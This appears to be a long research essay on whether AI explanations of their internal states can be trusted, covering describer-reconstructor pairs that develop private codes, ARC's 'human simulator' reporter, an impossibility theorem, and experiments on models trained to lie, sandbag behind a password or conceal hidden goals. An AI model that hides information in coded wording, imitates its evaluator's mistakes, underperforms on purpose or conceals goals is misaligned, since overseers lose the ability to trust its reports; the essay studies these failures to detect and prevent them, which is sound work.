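The pair that started from false summaries reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary pair, although over 99% of its claims were still false. Joint training also made the ordinary pair less truthful. These figures come from a small model and a fifth of the training documents Anthropic used for it, so they aren't an estimate of how often the Claude pairs are right.

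Training removes some useless text. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, it disappeared from the describer's output within 100 steps. Because the sentence was always the same, it took up space without giving the reconstructor any information. False claims that vary with the input can help the reconstructor, so the reconstruction loss doesn't push the describer to remove them.

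The mostly false explanations may have scored highly for at least two reasons. They usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a few true fragments like this may be enough. A pair that started from only the final paragraph of each summary reached an FVE of 0.67, which supports this reading. Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor has learned to decode, which would be a private convention. An overall score can't distinguish between the two.

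### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto's grounding test can in principle separate them. Dingeto applied it to a released describer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, using ordinary web text. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims that seemed important and replaced each with a false alternative, leaving the rest of the explanation unchanged. The original explanations scored 0.84 on average, but only 2.1% of the claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, compared with 4.2% at 0.02 and 1.6% at 0.10.

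An earlier editing model changed only the intended claim 68.4% of the time, and its oversized edits inflated apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model used for these results made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

The 2.1% is still a lower bound, because the test misses many grounded claims. In a control where the activation did encode a topic, a related test recovered it only 28% of the time. If the grounding test were equally insensitive to specific claims, the corrected figure would be 2.1%/0.28 = 7.5%, a small minority. Changing one claim at a time would also miss information that the explanation repeats. If two sentences each say that the passage is about dogs, the reconstructor can still get the topic from one when the other is changed.

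The reconstruction score comes mostly from the general subject. Paraphrasing the explanations left it at 0.75, but masking the content words reduced it to 0.04. Probes trained directly on the activations also recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the gist. Most of the missing details are apparently absent from the activation, so the describer guesses them. In the table of four cases, these guesses are mostly noise. The released pair therefore passes the reconstruction test without getting the details right, but there is little sign that it uses a code to do so.

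### Codes in an invented world

Dingeto found codes in a much simpler setting, where the truth of every claim was known. A template generated short stories with five facts: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories and took its activation after the first three facts but before the last two, so the activation could contain the name, the place and the object, but not the activity or the ending. The describer still stated all five, because it had first been trained on descriptions of whole stories.

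In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later she juggles and finds a bead. The describer wrote that Mia is at the market with a mirror, then paints and finds a shell. This explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94.

| Claim | Truth | Fall in score when changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 | True but unused |
| Market | Forest | 0.10 | Code |
| Mirror | Compass | 0.11 | Code |
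| Paint | Juggle | 0.14 | Code |
| Shell | Bead | 0.00 | Noise |

"Paint" is the most revealing claim. The activation contains nothing about the activity, so the describer cannot be reporting it. But the describer always has to name some activity, so its choice of word can encode other information for the reconstructor.

Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with these stories and two with a marketplace template. For the coded facts, the share of claims that were grounded was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

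### Replacing the reader

A false claim that affects the reconstruction could still be a near miss that would help any reader. To find out, Dingeto replaced the trained partner with an independent reconstructor that had never seen the pair's explanations. Grounding on the coded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. (These figures are shares of claims that count as grounded.)

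That fall could also occur if the new reconstructor were bad at its job, but comparing coded claims with true ones distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose that with the original partner, 80% of true claims and 70% of coded claims are grounded. A reconstructor that misses half of everything would reduce these shares to 40% and 35%. A competent one that knows English but not the code would leave the share for true claims near 80% and reduce the share for coded claims to almost nothing. Dingeto found the second pattern, in which grounding on true claims survives the replacement.

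Another possible explanation is that the independent reconstructor was unfamiliar with the phrasing. Dingeto trained further independent reconstructors on descriptions with different sentence frames and a different order of facts, and the results matched to within about 0.05 across three runs.

The test needs an independent reader, because two reconstructors trained on the same describer's output could both have learned the code. The test also needs some true, grounded claims for comparison, which are scarce in the released Qwen pair's explanations.

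It isn't clear how far these results apply to the Claude pairs. The invented world has small, fixed lists of words, and its describer learned to state facts that the activation couldn't contain. For joint training, Dingeto also selected high-scoring descriptions and trained on those, whereas Anthropic used reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. The runs are strong evidence that the reconstruction objective can produce private codes without any reward for secrecy, but they don't show how often this happens in a large model.

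### Fixes that failed

An obvious remedy is to reward the describer for grounded claims, which Dingeto tried in two ways on the released pair. The reward went up both times, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The describer had learned to merge and rearrange sentences, which changed the units the reward counted. Choosing the most truthful of five sampled explanations reduced the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%.

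Another approach is to train the target model to move its activations toward their reconstructions. This would make the explanation and the activation match better, but it caused a form of collapse. If an explanation conveys where the diamond is but not where the guard is, most of the distance between the activation and its reconstruction comes from the information about the guard, so erasing that information reduces the distance.

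Dingeto observed this at every training strength tested. Newly trained probes could no longer recover facts that probes could recover before, so the information hadn't just moved to another part of the activation. The target model still predicted text as well as before, so the usual measure of its performance did not reveal the loss. As with the twin networks, letting training change the target made agreement easier and the target less informative.

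### Training the model to stay readable

The fix that worked best also changes the target model, but it compares the activation with facts from outside the pair. Dingeto calls it RECAP, for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". Small linear heads read the activation and try to predict chosen facts, such as the place in the story. The model then trains on

total loss = next-word loss + w × prediction loss of the heads

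where w sets how much the chosen facts matter. Once this training is over, a new describer and reconstructor learn from the model's activations in the usual way.

In the invented world, newly trained probes could read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs. The next-word loss rose by 0.001 nats, equivalent to a 0.1% fall in the typical probability of the correct next word. New describers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The independent reconstructor's score differed from the trained partner's by about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 under standard training.

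Dingeto argues that codes can't form under RECAP because the heads read activations directly rather than through text. That explains why the heads don't use a verbal code, but the describer and reconstructor still communicate in text and could swap the meanings of two words without increasing their loss. More likely, the true facts became so easy to read that the warm start tied each word to its proper meaning before joint training began. Dingeto did not isolate the mechanism. In one set of runs, making only some of the facts readable prevented codes in the others too, contrary to Dingeto's expectation.

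The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real language model but very small by current standards. Here the chosen facts were whether each of 64 common content words appeared in the recent text.

| | Ordinary model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a new probe for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words in the explanation that are true | 6% | 44% |
| Words that are grounded (threshold 0.02) | 48% | 78% |

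The describer became far more truthful, but more than half of the words it stated were still false. The gap between the grounded share and the true share narrowed only from 42 to 33 percentage points, so RECAP didn't remove the wording that was false but useful to the partner. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed the gap between what a probe could read and what the describer wrote. Dingeto concludes that developers should check explanations against the probe rather than rely on the text. The probe also remained accurate on the chosen words in tests with deliberately misleading explanations.

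Training has to maintain the readability. When Dingeto removed the heads and kept training the model, most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved much of it. The heads themselves also collapsed in one case. With 512 words, most of them rare, they achieved a low loss by always predicting "absent". Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this, as class balancing would for a vault where thefts are rare.

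These results all come from one author and small models, and most of those outside the invented world come from single runs. RECAP also gives no benefit for facts that the developer didn't choose. On words just outside the chosen set, the RECAP model's probe was no better than the ordinary model's.

The larger difficulty for the vault is finding a source of facts to train on. Dingeto's template supplied the truth about every story, and the text showed which words it contained. A developer who wanted the detector to keep "the diamond is on the pedestal" readable would have no such source for tampered footage. Heads trained on people's labels could end up predicting what people believe, whether or not it is true.

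### Identifying a state without describing it

Two papers from 2026 argue that even an NLA without a private code may fail to give true descriptions, because a false explanation can still distinguish an activation from other activations, which is all that reconstruction requires.

Denamganaï tested this with a released pair based on Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into activations, and the test selected the explanation whose activation was closest to the original activation. When the other candidates were explanations of other conversations, the test selected the correct explanation in all 320 comparisons. When each of the others was the correct explanation with one claim altered, such as "trademark" changed to "copyright", the test selected the unaltered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is about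 1.5 standard errors above chance.

The experiment assumes that the describer's own explanation is true, but the tests of individual claims suggest that it often isn't. A comparison between two false claims should come out near 50%, so the result may reflect bad explanations as well as a reconstructor that can't detect small errors. The result also covers only claims that someone could check against the conversation, not claims about what the model intends.

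Denamganaï also tested whether private conventions were the cause by having another language model reword the explanations without changing their meaning. This moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting an explanation of a different conversation did, and Denamganaï concludes that private conventions were not responsible. The result is evidence against codes in the exact wording, but like Anthropic's paraphrase test, this test would not detect codes carried by the meaning, because rewording preserves them.

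Šekrst and Geld make the argument with a two-part explanation. The first part is that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the activation. If so, the second could be removed, or replaced with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without much effect on the score.

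They acknowledge this is a limiting case, since most added words move the reconstruction somewhat. But training rewards a claim for moving the reconstruction closer to the original, and a false claim about a related subject can do that too. They point to Anthropic's own finding that deleting related false claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones.

The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treat a good reconstruction as proof, and they back up each case study with another method. Šekrst and Geld accept this for behaviour that researchers can test independently, but they are concerned about the cases where people most want the tool. For example, Anthropic reports signs that Opus 4.6 suspected an evaluation on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The measure also changes as expected when researchers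 make the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that responds to artificial prompts or a benchmark's format would change in the same way, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

They propose checking such claims by editing them, as in the rabbit experiment. If an edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes to match the edit. Changing "cat" to "dog" in the vault's explanation would alter the reconstruction, but adding the difference to the detector's state probably wouldn't put a dog in the predicted footage.

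## Reporters that predict what a person would conclude

Replacing the trained reader exposes a private code, because an outsider can't decode it. The same test doesn't detect a human simulator, because its answers are in ordinary English. Its answer "safe" means that the diamond is safe, but it chooses that answer by predicting what a person would believe after watching the footage.

### Two routes to an answer

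Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets to describe the two kinds of reporter. A Bayes net is a diagram of the quantities in a situation, with arrows showing which depend directly on which others and probabilities for each dependence. Inference means calculating how likely each value of the unknown quantities is, given the known ones. In ARC's test case, the detector predicts the footage by inference in a large Bayes net, which may include details as fine as the voltage on a wire. The person who labels the footage also reasons with a Bayes net, but its quantities are coarser, such as whether the diamond is in the room.

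Let z be the detector's state once it has worked out what will happen. Then

honest answer = R( T(z) )

human simulator's answer = R( B( v(z) ) )

T translates the detector's state into human categories. The simulator instead copies the footage and the actions, v(z), out of the state, and B gives the beliefs a person would form from them. R then reads the answer to the question off the output of T or B. Both reporters use the same R, so both use words in the ordinary way. But the simulator uses only what passes through v, so it gives the same answer for two states that contain the same footage if a person couldn't tell from the actions what was different.

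A human simulator can be wrong even when the person it simulates reasons carefully. Suppose a guard starts the night believing there is a 98.9% chance that the diamond will stay safe, a 1% chance of a visible theft and a 0.1% chance that a thief will take it and fake the footage. The guard then sees the diamond on its pedestal, which rules out a visible theft. The probability that the diamond is safe becomes 0.989/(0.989 + 0.001), or 99.9%, so "safe" is a sensible conclusion from what the guard saw. The detector has modeled how the tampering affects the camera, and might put the probability of a theft at 97%. The honest reporter then answers "stolen", while the human simulator answers "safe" with great confidence.

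In the archive of 100 scenes, the two reporters give different answers only on the ten tampered scenes, where the simulator always answers "safe" and the honest reporter always answers "stolen".

### Why it is the hardest form to exclude

The simulator passes a check for collapse. It answers "stolen" on 20 of the 100 scenes, so its answers have a standard deviation of 0.40. The honest reporter answers "stolen" on 30, for a standard deviation of 0.46. The difference is small, and an honest reporter would also have a standard deviation of 0.40 in an archive with only 20 thefts.

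More labels from the same person don't expose it either, because it is wrong only where that person would be wrong too.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better labels from better-informed people. In one, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the other observers and then labels the scene. Suppose the camera has 100 software weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 checks for those, finds no sign that they were used and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the scene wrong, and training on the operator's label penalizes it.

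But training could then produce a simulator of a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would match the operator's labels but still miss an attack that relied on something no person knows, such as an unfamiliar property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. AI assistants could teach people about transistors, but the simulator would then imitate people who had learned from the assistants. Each improvement makes the vault safer by reducing the number of scenes on which the simulator and the honest reporter differ, but nobody can label the scenes that remain.

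Christiano and colleagues doubt that assistants could always close the gap with a reasonable amount of compute. Gradient descent may find a way to predict some system with much less compute than any scientific process would need to explain it. For example, they suspect that a future network that can also explain why a protein folds as it does would take much more compute to train than one that only predicts how it folds. People could in principle adopt the detector's way of modelling the world, but it might have no concept of "diamond", and they would still have to work out how to translate it.

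This argument is about the worst case. A reporter that simulates well-assisted people is good enough if the vault's planning system never finds an attack those people would miss.

### Simplicity, computation and mistaken labels

When two reporters match every label, they have the same loss on those labels, so other factors determine which one training produces. Christiano and colleagues identify three that could favour the human simulator.

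One is simplicity. Translation looks simpler at first, because it requires only a rule for recognising each human concept in the detector's state, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the human model stays the same size however large the detector becomes, and the translation can keep growing. Take the question of how many people are in a room. If the detector represents solid objects, the translation may be short. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translation has to assemble people out of smaller and smaller pieces. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is unrealistic and can't continue for ever, since the physical world is only finitely complex. They add that existing networks already look complicated enough inside for translation to be difficult. (The next section compares an honest head and an imitating one in bits.)

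The simulator may also need less computation than the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The detector tracks every cell. People see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and explain changes in these counts with a few kinds of object. The honest reporter has to check every cell in an object's pattern to tell whether the object is present, while the simulator works from the counts. If an object covers a trillion cells, it covers a million blocks, so a simulator that spends 1,000 steps on each count needs a thousandth as many steps as an honest reporter that spends one step on each cell.

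However, an honest reporter can reuse the hard inferences the detector has already made, while the simulator has to infer what happened from the footage all over again, which can take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider this advantage of the simulator less secure than the others they examine. They leave open whether a clever choice of training questions could make honesty take less computation than simulation, which is the idea behind some of the penalties in a later section. The questions would have to be harder for the simulator than for the honest reporter. Asking for the contents of an encrypted message, for example, would not help, because neither reporter could work them out.

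The third advantage comes from certain kinds of mistakes in the labels. Suppose a labeller presses the wrong key at random on 10% of scenes. The true answer is still the best prediction of the label, because it matches 90% of the time, so random slips give the simulator no advantage. If the same labeller makes all the mistakes on tampered footage, "safe" is the best prediction on those scenes, and the simulator predicts the labels better than the honest reporter does. With several labellers, the best prediction is the majority's label, so it is "stolen" if 60% of them notice a certain kind of tampering and "safe" if only 40% do.

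Friedl and colleagues make the same distinction between noisy and learnable mistakes. Honesty can still be the best policy when mistakes are noisy, but a capable system can predict learnable mistakes and will benefit from reproducing them.

The more labels the reporter needs, the more accurate they have to be. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 examples are enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, since the training set will probably contain no mistakes, but that a reporter needing a billion examples would require an error rate below one in a billion. They suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour.

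They consider these remedies promising and worry more about what happens when the labels are perfect. They also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who seems tentatively hopeful about current systems. He expects label errors to cause trouble in sufficiently powerful systems, because the best predictor of the labels will always involve a model of the person who gave them.

### Why reading the detector doesn't help

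The detector's state contains evidence of the tampering, but it also contains the footage, because the detector has to produce it. A reporter tied to that state can therefore still use only the footage and ignore the evidence of tampering.

A consistency loss can even favour the simulator over the honest reporter. If the developer penalises any answer that conflicts with the predicted footage, the simulator never incurs the penalty, because it bases its answers on that footage. The honest reporter incurs it on all ten tampered scenes, where it answers "stolen" while the footage shows a diamond. A penalty that compared the answer with the detector's own estimate of the diamond's location would favour the honest reporter instead. But to write that penalty, the developer would need to know which of the detector's numbers record the location and how to interpret them, and would then hardly need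 a reporter.

The detector often represents people as well. Guards in the footage act on their beliefs, so a guard who thinks the diamond is gone runs for the alarm instead of drinking coffee. A detector that predicts these scenes well must have some model of how people draw conclusions from what they see, and a reporter can reuse that model instead of learning its own. Christiano and colleagues think such reuse is almost inevitable when developers train the detector and the reporter together.

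A developer might try to keep the detector's knowledge of people away from the reporter. Christiano and colleagues don't expect this to be enough, because the reporter could still learn its own model of human reasoning, and that model could be simpler than an honest translation of the detector's state. Their main examples therefore assume a reporter that gets no help from the detector's knowledge of people.

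### The impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues formalised the worry about human simulators as a theorem. Their proof uses causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues used in *Agent Incentives* to analyse the incentives of AI systems. These diagrams contain chance variables, which describe the world; decision variables, which describe what the system does; and utility variables, which give the score that training rewards. Arrows show which variables directly influence others, and an arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the value of the variable the arrow comes from.

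In the diagram of the vault, arrows run from "a thief has taken the diamond" and "a thief has tampered with the camera" to the footage. Other arrows run from the reporter's evidence to its answer, and from the answer to its score.

A variable is observable for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and latent otherwise. The same distinction applies to the evaluator who marks the answers. If the evaluator sees only the footage, the diamond's location is latent, so the diagram can't have an arrow from the location to the score. The score depends instead on the evaluator's best guess about the location. An answer earns 1 if it matches that guess and 0 otherwise.

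The probabilities in the diagram can also change, for instance when more skilful thieves arrive, and training covers only some of the resulting conditions. Friedl and colleagues call a system robustly capable on a set of conditions if its answers earn the highest possible expected score under each one.

The formal definition of honesty uses the system's own model of the world, written A here. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible answer y′,

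P_A( Y = y | what the system observes ) ≥ P_A( Y = y′ | what the system observes )

The definition assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that the system isn't mistaken about its own observations.

Friedl and colleagues first show that if a system is capable enough and its observations settle the question, its honest answers are exactly the true ones. An evaluator who was always right would therefore reward honesty by rewarding truth. Two further results concern the difficulties that arise when evaluators are sometimes wrong.

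In the first case, the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Every robustly capable system then simulates the evaluator, because the score depends only on the evaluator's verdict, and on some questions the likely verdict differs from the likely truth.

The second is the impossibility theorem, and it allows the feedback to be perfect during training. It has three premises:

- The score is the evaluator's best guess about whether the answer is right.
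- The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under other conditions.
- The training method is indifferent between robustly capable systems, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

It follows that training may produce a system that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one.

The proof compares two goals a system might have learned. One, U, is to give the answer that is most likely to be true. The other, Ũ, is to match the evaluator.

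| Scene | What the system's evidence indicates | Evaluator's verdict | Best answer for U | Best answer for Ũ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible theft (in training) | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Tampered footage (after training) | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both U and Ũ. A system that pursues Ũ everywhere therefore gets a perfect score in training, and a training method that favors neither goal may produce it. When the system is later shown tampered footage, it answers "safe", which is still the best answer for Ũ but scores nothing under U.

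### What the theorem leaves open

The proof is short because much of the result follows directly from the premise of indifference. According to the abstract, the result applies to any feedback-based strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour". An honest reporter and a human simulator behave identically throughout training, so feedback on their behaviour can't distinguish them. But gradient descent may still favour one of them, for example because it is simpler. If developers knew that gradient descent favoured the honest reporter, the training method would no longer be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply. Friedl and colleagues have shown that perfect feedback can't replace this knowledge.

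The theorem's conclusion is also only that training "may" produce a simulator. A method that produced an honest reporter 99 times in 100 would be consistent with it, as would a method that had always worked so far, if nobody could explain why.

Examining a system's internals could also help, since two systems can behave identically but compute their answers differently. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, but leave the details to future work. Such a method would still have to identify which internal computation is the honest one.

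Some of the assumptions make the problem easier. Sharing the same variables rules out the case where the detector has no variable for "diamond", and the questions can ask only for a variable's value, not why something happened. The result about learnable mistakes also requires, among other things, that the system's answer affect nothing else that influences its score. This condition fits a reporter answering questions about recorded footage better than one whose answers change what the vault does next.

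### What trained models do

The theorem doesn't establish how often real training leads to simulation, so researchers have to measure this experimentally. In 2023, Collin Burns and other researchers at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, with the weaker model standing in for a fallible person. The strong models generally became more accurate than the weak ones, but they also copied some of their errors. A perfect simulator would have been exactly as accurate as the weak model it was trained on, so the strong models were neither fully honest nor pure simulators. Goel and colleagues found a similar mixture in more recent experiments, where large models trained on a small model's answers were right on many of the questions the small model got wrong.

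Also in 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced the "quirky" models, the Alice-and-Bob kind on which EleutherAI tested VINC-S. Probes on the activations could recover correct answers even where the model had learned to output somebody else's wrong ones. But the probes needed correct labels, and the vault's owner has none for tampered footage.

A newer experiment tests whether training for honesty in some situations carries over to others. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used five settings in which versions of Anthropic's Claude make statements they appear to "believe" are false. They allowed themselves no labels or examples from these settings, reasoning that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers. Their main method trained each model on unrelated conversations in which it admits to having harmful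 instructions or to having just given a dishonest answer.

On average, this raised the share of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as code had much less effect, so the improvement did not come simply from the models losing the ability to lie.

In a setting similar to the vault, Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny doing so. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the denial is true, but the model can read it, since it follows the instructions. After honesty training and with the honesty prompt, the model was honest about 80% of the time or more. In one example, it decoded the instruction and reported what it meant, which a reporter imitating an overseer without the key couldn't have done. The honesty training used conversations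 where a reader could see the harmful instructions, so honesty had carried over from cases people could check to one where they would need the key.

Another setting resembles a reporter that has learned a weaker person's mistakes. In it, a model solves maths problems at the level of a stronger model when the prompt contains a password, and imitates a weaker model when it doesn't. The best method recovered 58% of the performance the model has with the password. Some evidence also suggests that the model could recognise the mistakes it was imitating. When Wang and colleagues showed it solutions it had produced without the password and asked whether they contained false statements, its judgements had an AUROC of 0.87. In another test, they had the model continue the conversation as the user, and the imagined user called 77% of wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of correct ones. Wang and colleagues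 caution that the model may not have settled beliefs about these problems.

The method did worst on a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it. Honesty training alone produced honest responses to 36% of questions about the goal, compared with 10% for prompting alone. It isn't clear how much the model could have reported, because nobody knows how well it understands its own goal.

Wang and colleagues also tried to give models a separate "honest-only" mode, marked by a tag and meant to keep the assistant's knowledge without its tendency to lie. This is a little like adding an honest head to a model that already has a dishonest one. It didn't clearly work. The models sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training that mode also made the ordinary assistant more honest, so the two were not really separate.

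These results are encouraging but limited. Three of the five models had been specially trained to lie, and further training may undo that more easily than a habit of lying that arose on its own. Some of the honesty data resembled one of the test settings. The models are also several generations old. A reporter that is dishonest a third of the time would be too unreliable for guarding a diamond.

Later work suggests that the choice of reward matters too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when rewards for checkable answers teach a model to bluff, or make claims it can't support. It offers a way to predict bluffing before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, code and grade-school maths, and nobody has tested whether the predictions hold for larger models or open-ended questions. Bluffing also differs from human simulation,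 since a simulator may deny a theft even when the detector has excellent evidence of it.

### Whether honesty is the natural generalization

Optimists think that a reporter trained on easy questions will probably answer hard ones honestly too. The detector already has to work out what happened in order to predict the footage. Once it has done so, reporting the result looks more direct than ignoring it and reconstructing what somebody else would believe. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight, and they say that people who expect alignment to go well in practice often rely on some version of it. (Others expect to avoid the problem by using only weaker systems whose work people can follow in small pieces.)

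Some evidence supports the optimists, including the model that decoded its secret instruction and Internal Coherence Maximization, whose labels on TruthfulQA mostly matched the truth rather than popular misconceptions. But almost half of Farquhar and colleagues' probes reproduced a character's mistakes about companies.

ARC replies that the optimists have only described a hope about training. When the two reporters have the same loss, it isn't obvious which one gradient descent will find, so Christiano and colleagues want either an argument that the method won't fail or a different method. They reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case where the resulting reporter gives a clearly false answer to a simple question despite "knowing" better. They set this standard because they fear that a method could work on systems around human level and fail soon afterwards, with little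 warning and too little time to replace it.

The standard is useful for finding weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how likely a failure is. In 2021, Christiano gave roughly even odds that any method could meet it. An optimist can accept ARC's counterexamples and the impossibility theorem and still expect honest reporters most of the time.

More experiments could narrow the disagreement if they used cases where researchers know the truth but the people who labelled the training data would have got it wrong. For example, the vault's developer could secretly stage tampering that fools every labeller, keep those scenes out of training, and then question the reporter about them. If it answered "stolen", it would not be imitating the labellers. But it could still be imitating someone as well informed as the developer, and would then miss any trick the developer couldn't have thought of.

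## Using agreement between two heads to favour honest answers

In 2021, before ARC published the vault example, Christiano proposed using agreement to shorten the description of an honest reporter, rather than treating a match as a sign of truth. This would remove the advantage that a human simulator gets from being simpler.

The design puts two heads on one world model, an honest head and an imitating head that predicts a person's answer. (Christiano calls them the "intended" and "instrumental" heads.)

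### The price of an honest head

The argument assumes a simplicity prior, under which a component that takes k bits to describe has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ before training, so each extra bit halves the probability. This prior is a rough stand-in for whatever makes gradient descent favour one solution over another that fits the labels equally well.

In Christiano's illustration, the world model takes N bits, where N is about a trillion. The honest head takes 10,000 bits and the imitating head only 1,000. Imitation takes fewer bits because the head can reuse the world model's predictions of people and only has to specify where in the model to find them. The honest head needs the many rules that connect the state of the vault to natural language.

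Ordinary training can therefore produce either a human simulator, which takes N + 1,000 bits to specify, or an honest reporter, which takes N + 10,000. Even if both match every label, the honest reporter's prior probability is 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ times lower.

The gap may be smaller than this, or absent. Hubinger (2021), who worked on the idea with Christiano, notes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that an honest head might reuse the modelled people's knowledge of language. But if the world model represents people as collections of neurons, that knowledge may be hard to extract. If it represents their reasoning at a higher level, including their biases, the simplest option would be to copy that reasoning along with its mistakes, and the "honest" head would become another imitator.

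### Drawing the parameters in two stages

An honest reporter has to specify language twice, once in the honest head and again in its model of people. Christiano proposes specifying language first and using that specification to narrow down the model of people.

We can think of a network's parameters as drawn at random in two stages, with simpler choices more likely. The first stage sets both heads and part of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage sets the rest of the world model, including the part that models people. If the two heads then disagree anywhere on the training set, we keep the first draw and repeat the second until they agree. We then use the labels to check which of the resulting networks fit the data.

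Most randomly drawn people would talk nonsense. For example, a modelled guard might call the vault "safe" while watching a thief leave with the diamond. The imitating head would repeat the guard's answer, the honest head would answer "stolen", and we would discard the draw.

In an invented example, specifying an honest head takes 8 bits and specifying an imitating head takes 2. There are 1,024 equally likely models of people, so picking out the one correct model takes 10 bits. Suppose an honest head and an imitating head agree under only 4 of these models, including the correct one. Discarding the rest raises the correct model's probability to 1/4, so picking it out takes only 2 bits, and the total is 8 + 2 + 2 = 12 bits. Two imitating heads agree under all 1,024 models, so none are discarded. The first head takes 2 bits, the second adds almost none because it copies the first, and the model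 of people still takes 10, so the total is also about 12 bits.

Keeping the first draw matters. If we restarted from the beginning after every disagreement, all networks with agreeing heads would become more probable by the same factor, and the honest-and-imitating pair would still take 20 bits to specify, against 12.

In Christiano's version, the first stage contains half the world model and both heads, for N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally cost N/2, bringing the total to N + 11,000, which is worse than an honest head on its own. But if the heads agree in only one of every 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ second draws, agreement saves 10,000 bits:

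(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

That is level with plain imitation.

The figure of 10,000 depends on Christiano's assumption that a randomly drawn person is as unlikely to use language correctly as a randomly drawn head. If correct speakers are more common, say one in 2⁶⁰⁰⁰, the heads agree more often and the saving is only 6,000 bits. The total is then N + 5,000, and imitation is favoured by 4,000 bits. In Christiano's extreme example, the world model simulates physics from the big bang until creatures with language take over, so a random world might well contain competent speakers. He thinks such cases are manageable if people label the data with help from AI systems, but he doesn't work them out.

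The training set also needs enough questions to produce the saving. Suppose a random model of people matches the honest head on each yes-or-no question half the time. Then only one model in 2⁹⁰ will agree with it on all 90 vault scenes that people can judge, which saves 90 bits. Saving 10,000 bits would take at least 10,000 such questions, and more if some answers follow from others.

Even a perfect training set can't give the honest head an advantage. One way to make the heads agree is to build a copy of the honest head into the modelled people. This takes about 10,000 bits, so the heads will agree in at least one draw in roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Christiano concludes that the method can at best make up for the bits needed to specify the honest head, which removes its disadvantage.

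### Why the heads need not become identical

For a neural network, Christiano replaces the random draws with a score that training tries to maximise. Let θ₀ be the starting parameters, θ₁ the parameters after the first stage and θ₂ the final ones. L(θ₂) is the log probability that the first head gives to the labels, C(θ₂) is the average difference between the heads on the training set, and λ is a large number. Leaving out constants,

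score = L(θ₂) − |θ₁ − θ₀|² − |θ₂ − θ₁|² − λC(θ₂) − log ∫ exp( −|θ′ − θ₁|² − λC(θ′) ) dθ′

The first term measures fit. The next two penalise large changes to the parameters, and the fourth is an ordinary consistency loss. The integral adds up all the second stages θ′ that could have followed θ₁, giving most weight to those near θ₁ whose heads agree. When there are few such stages, the integral is small and the score goes up. So the last term favours a first stage from which agreement is hard to reach, while the fourth requires the finished network to reach it.

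Several readers asked why the two heads wouldn't become identical, since copying one head is the easiest way to make them match. John Schulman, then at OpenAI, suggested that the score was highest when θ₁ and θ₂ were both the solution that ordinary training would find. Christiano replied that it is already better to put θ₁ halfway to that solution, because moving a parameter by 1 in a single stage incurs a penalty of 1, but two moves of a half incur 0.25 each. He added that, because of the last term, the score may be higher if the first stage pushes the heads apart in a way that lets improvements to the world model bring them back together. Schulman then accepted that "the solution is nontrivial", though he thought the first step alone left the problem underconstrained.

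Identical heads are still possible, since two imitating heads take N + 1,000 bits to specify, the same as the pair Christiano wants.

A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a related worry. If the heads have to match, training must in effect draw the same function twice, which squares its probability. Imitation's advantage would then double from 9,000 bits to 18,000. Hubinger agreed that this would happen if training drew the shared world model before the heads. In the arrangement he and Christiano want, training draws the heads first. The heads are different functions of the statements the world model supplies, and they give the same answers only once a correct model of people is in place.

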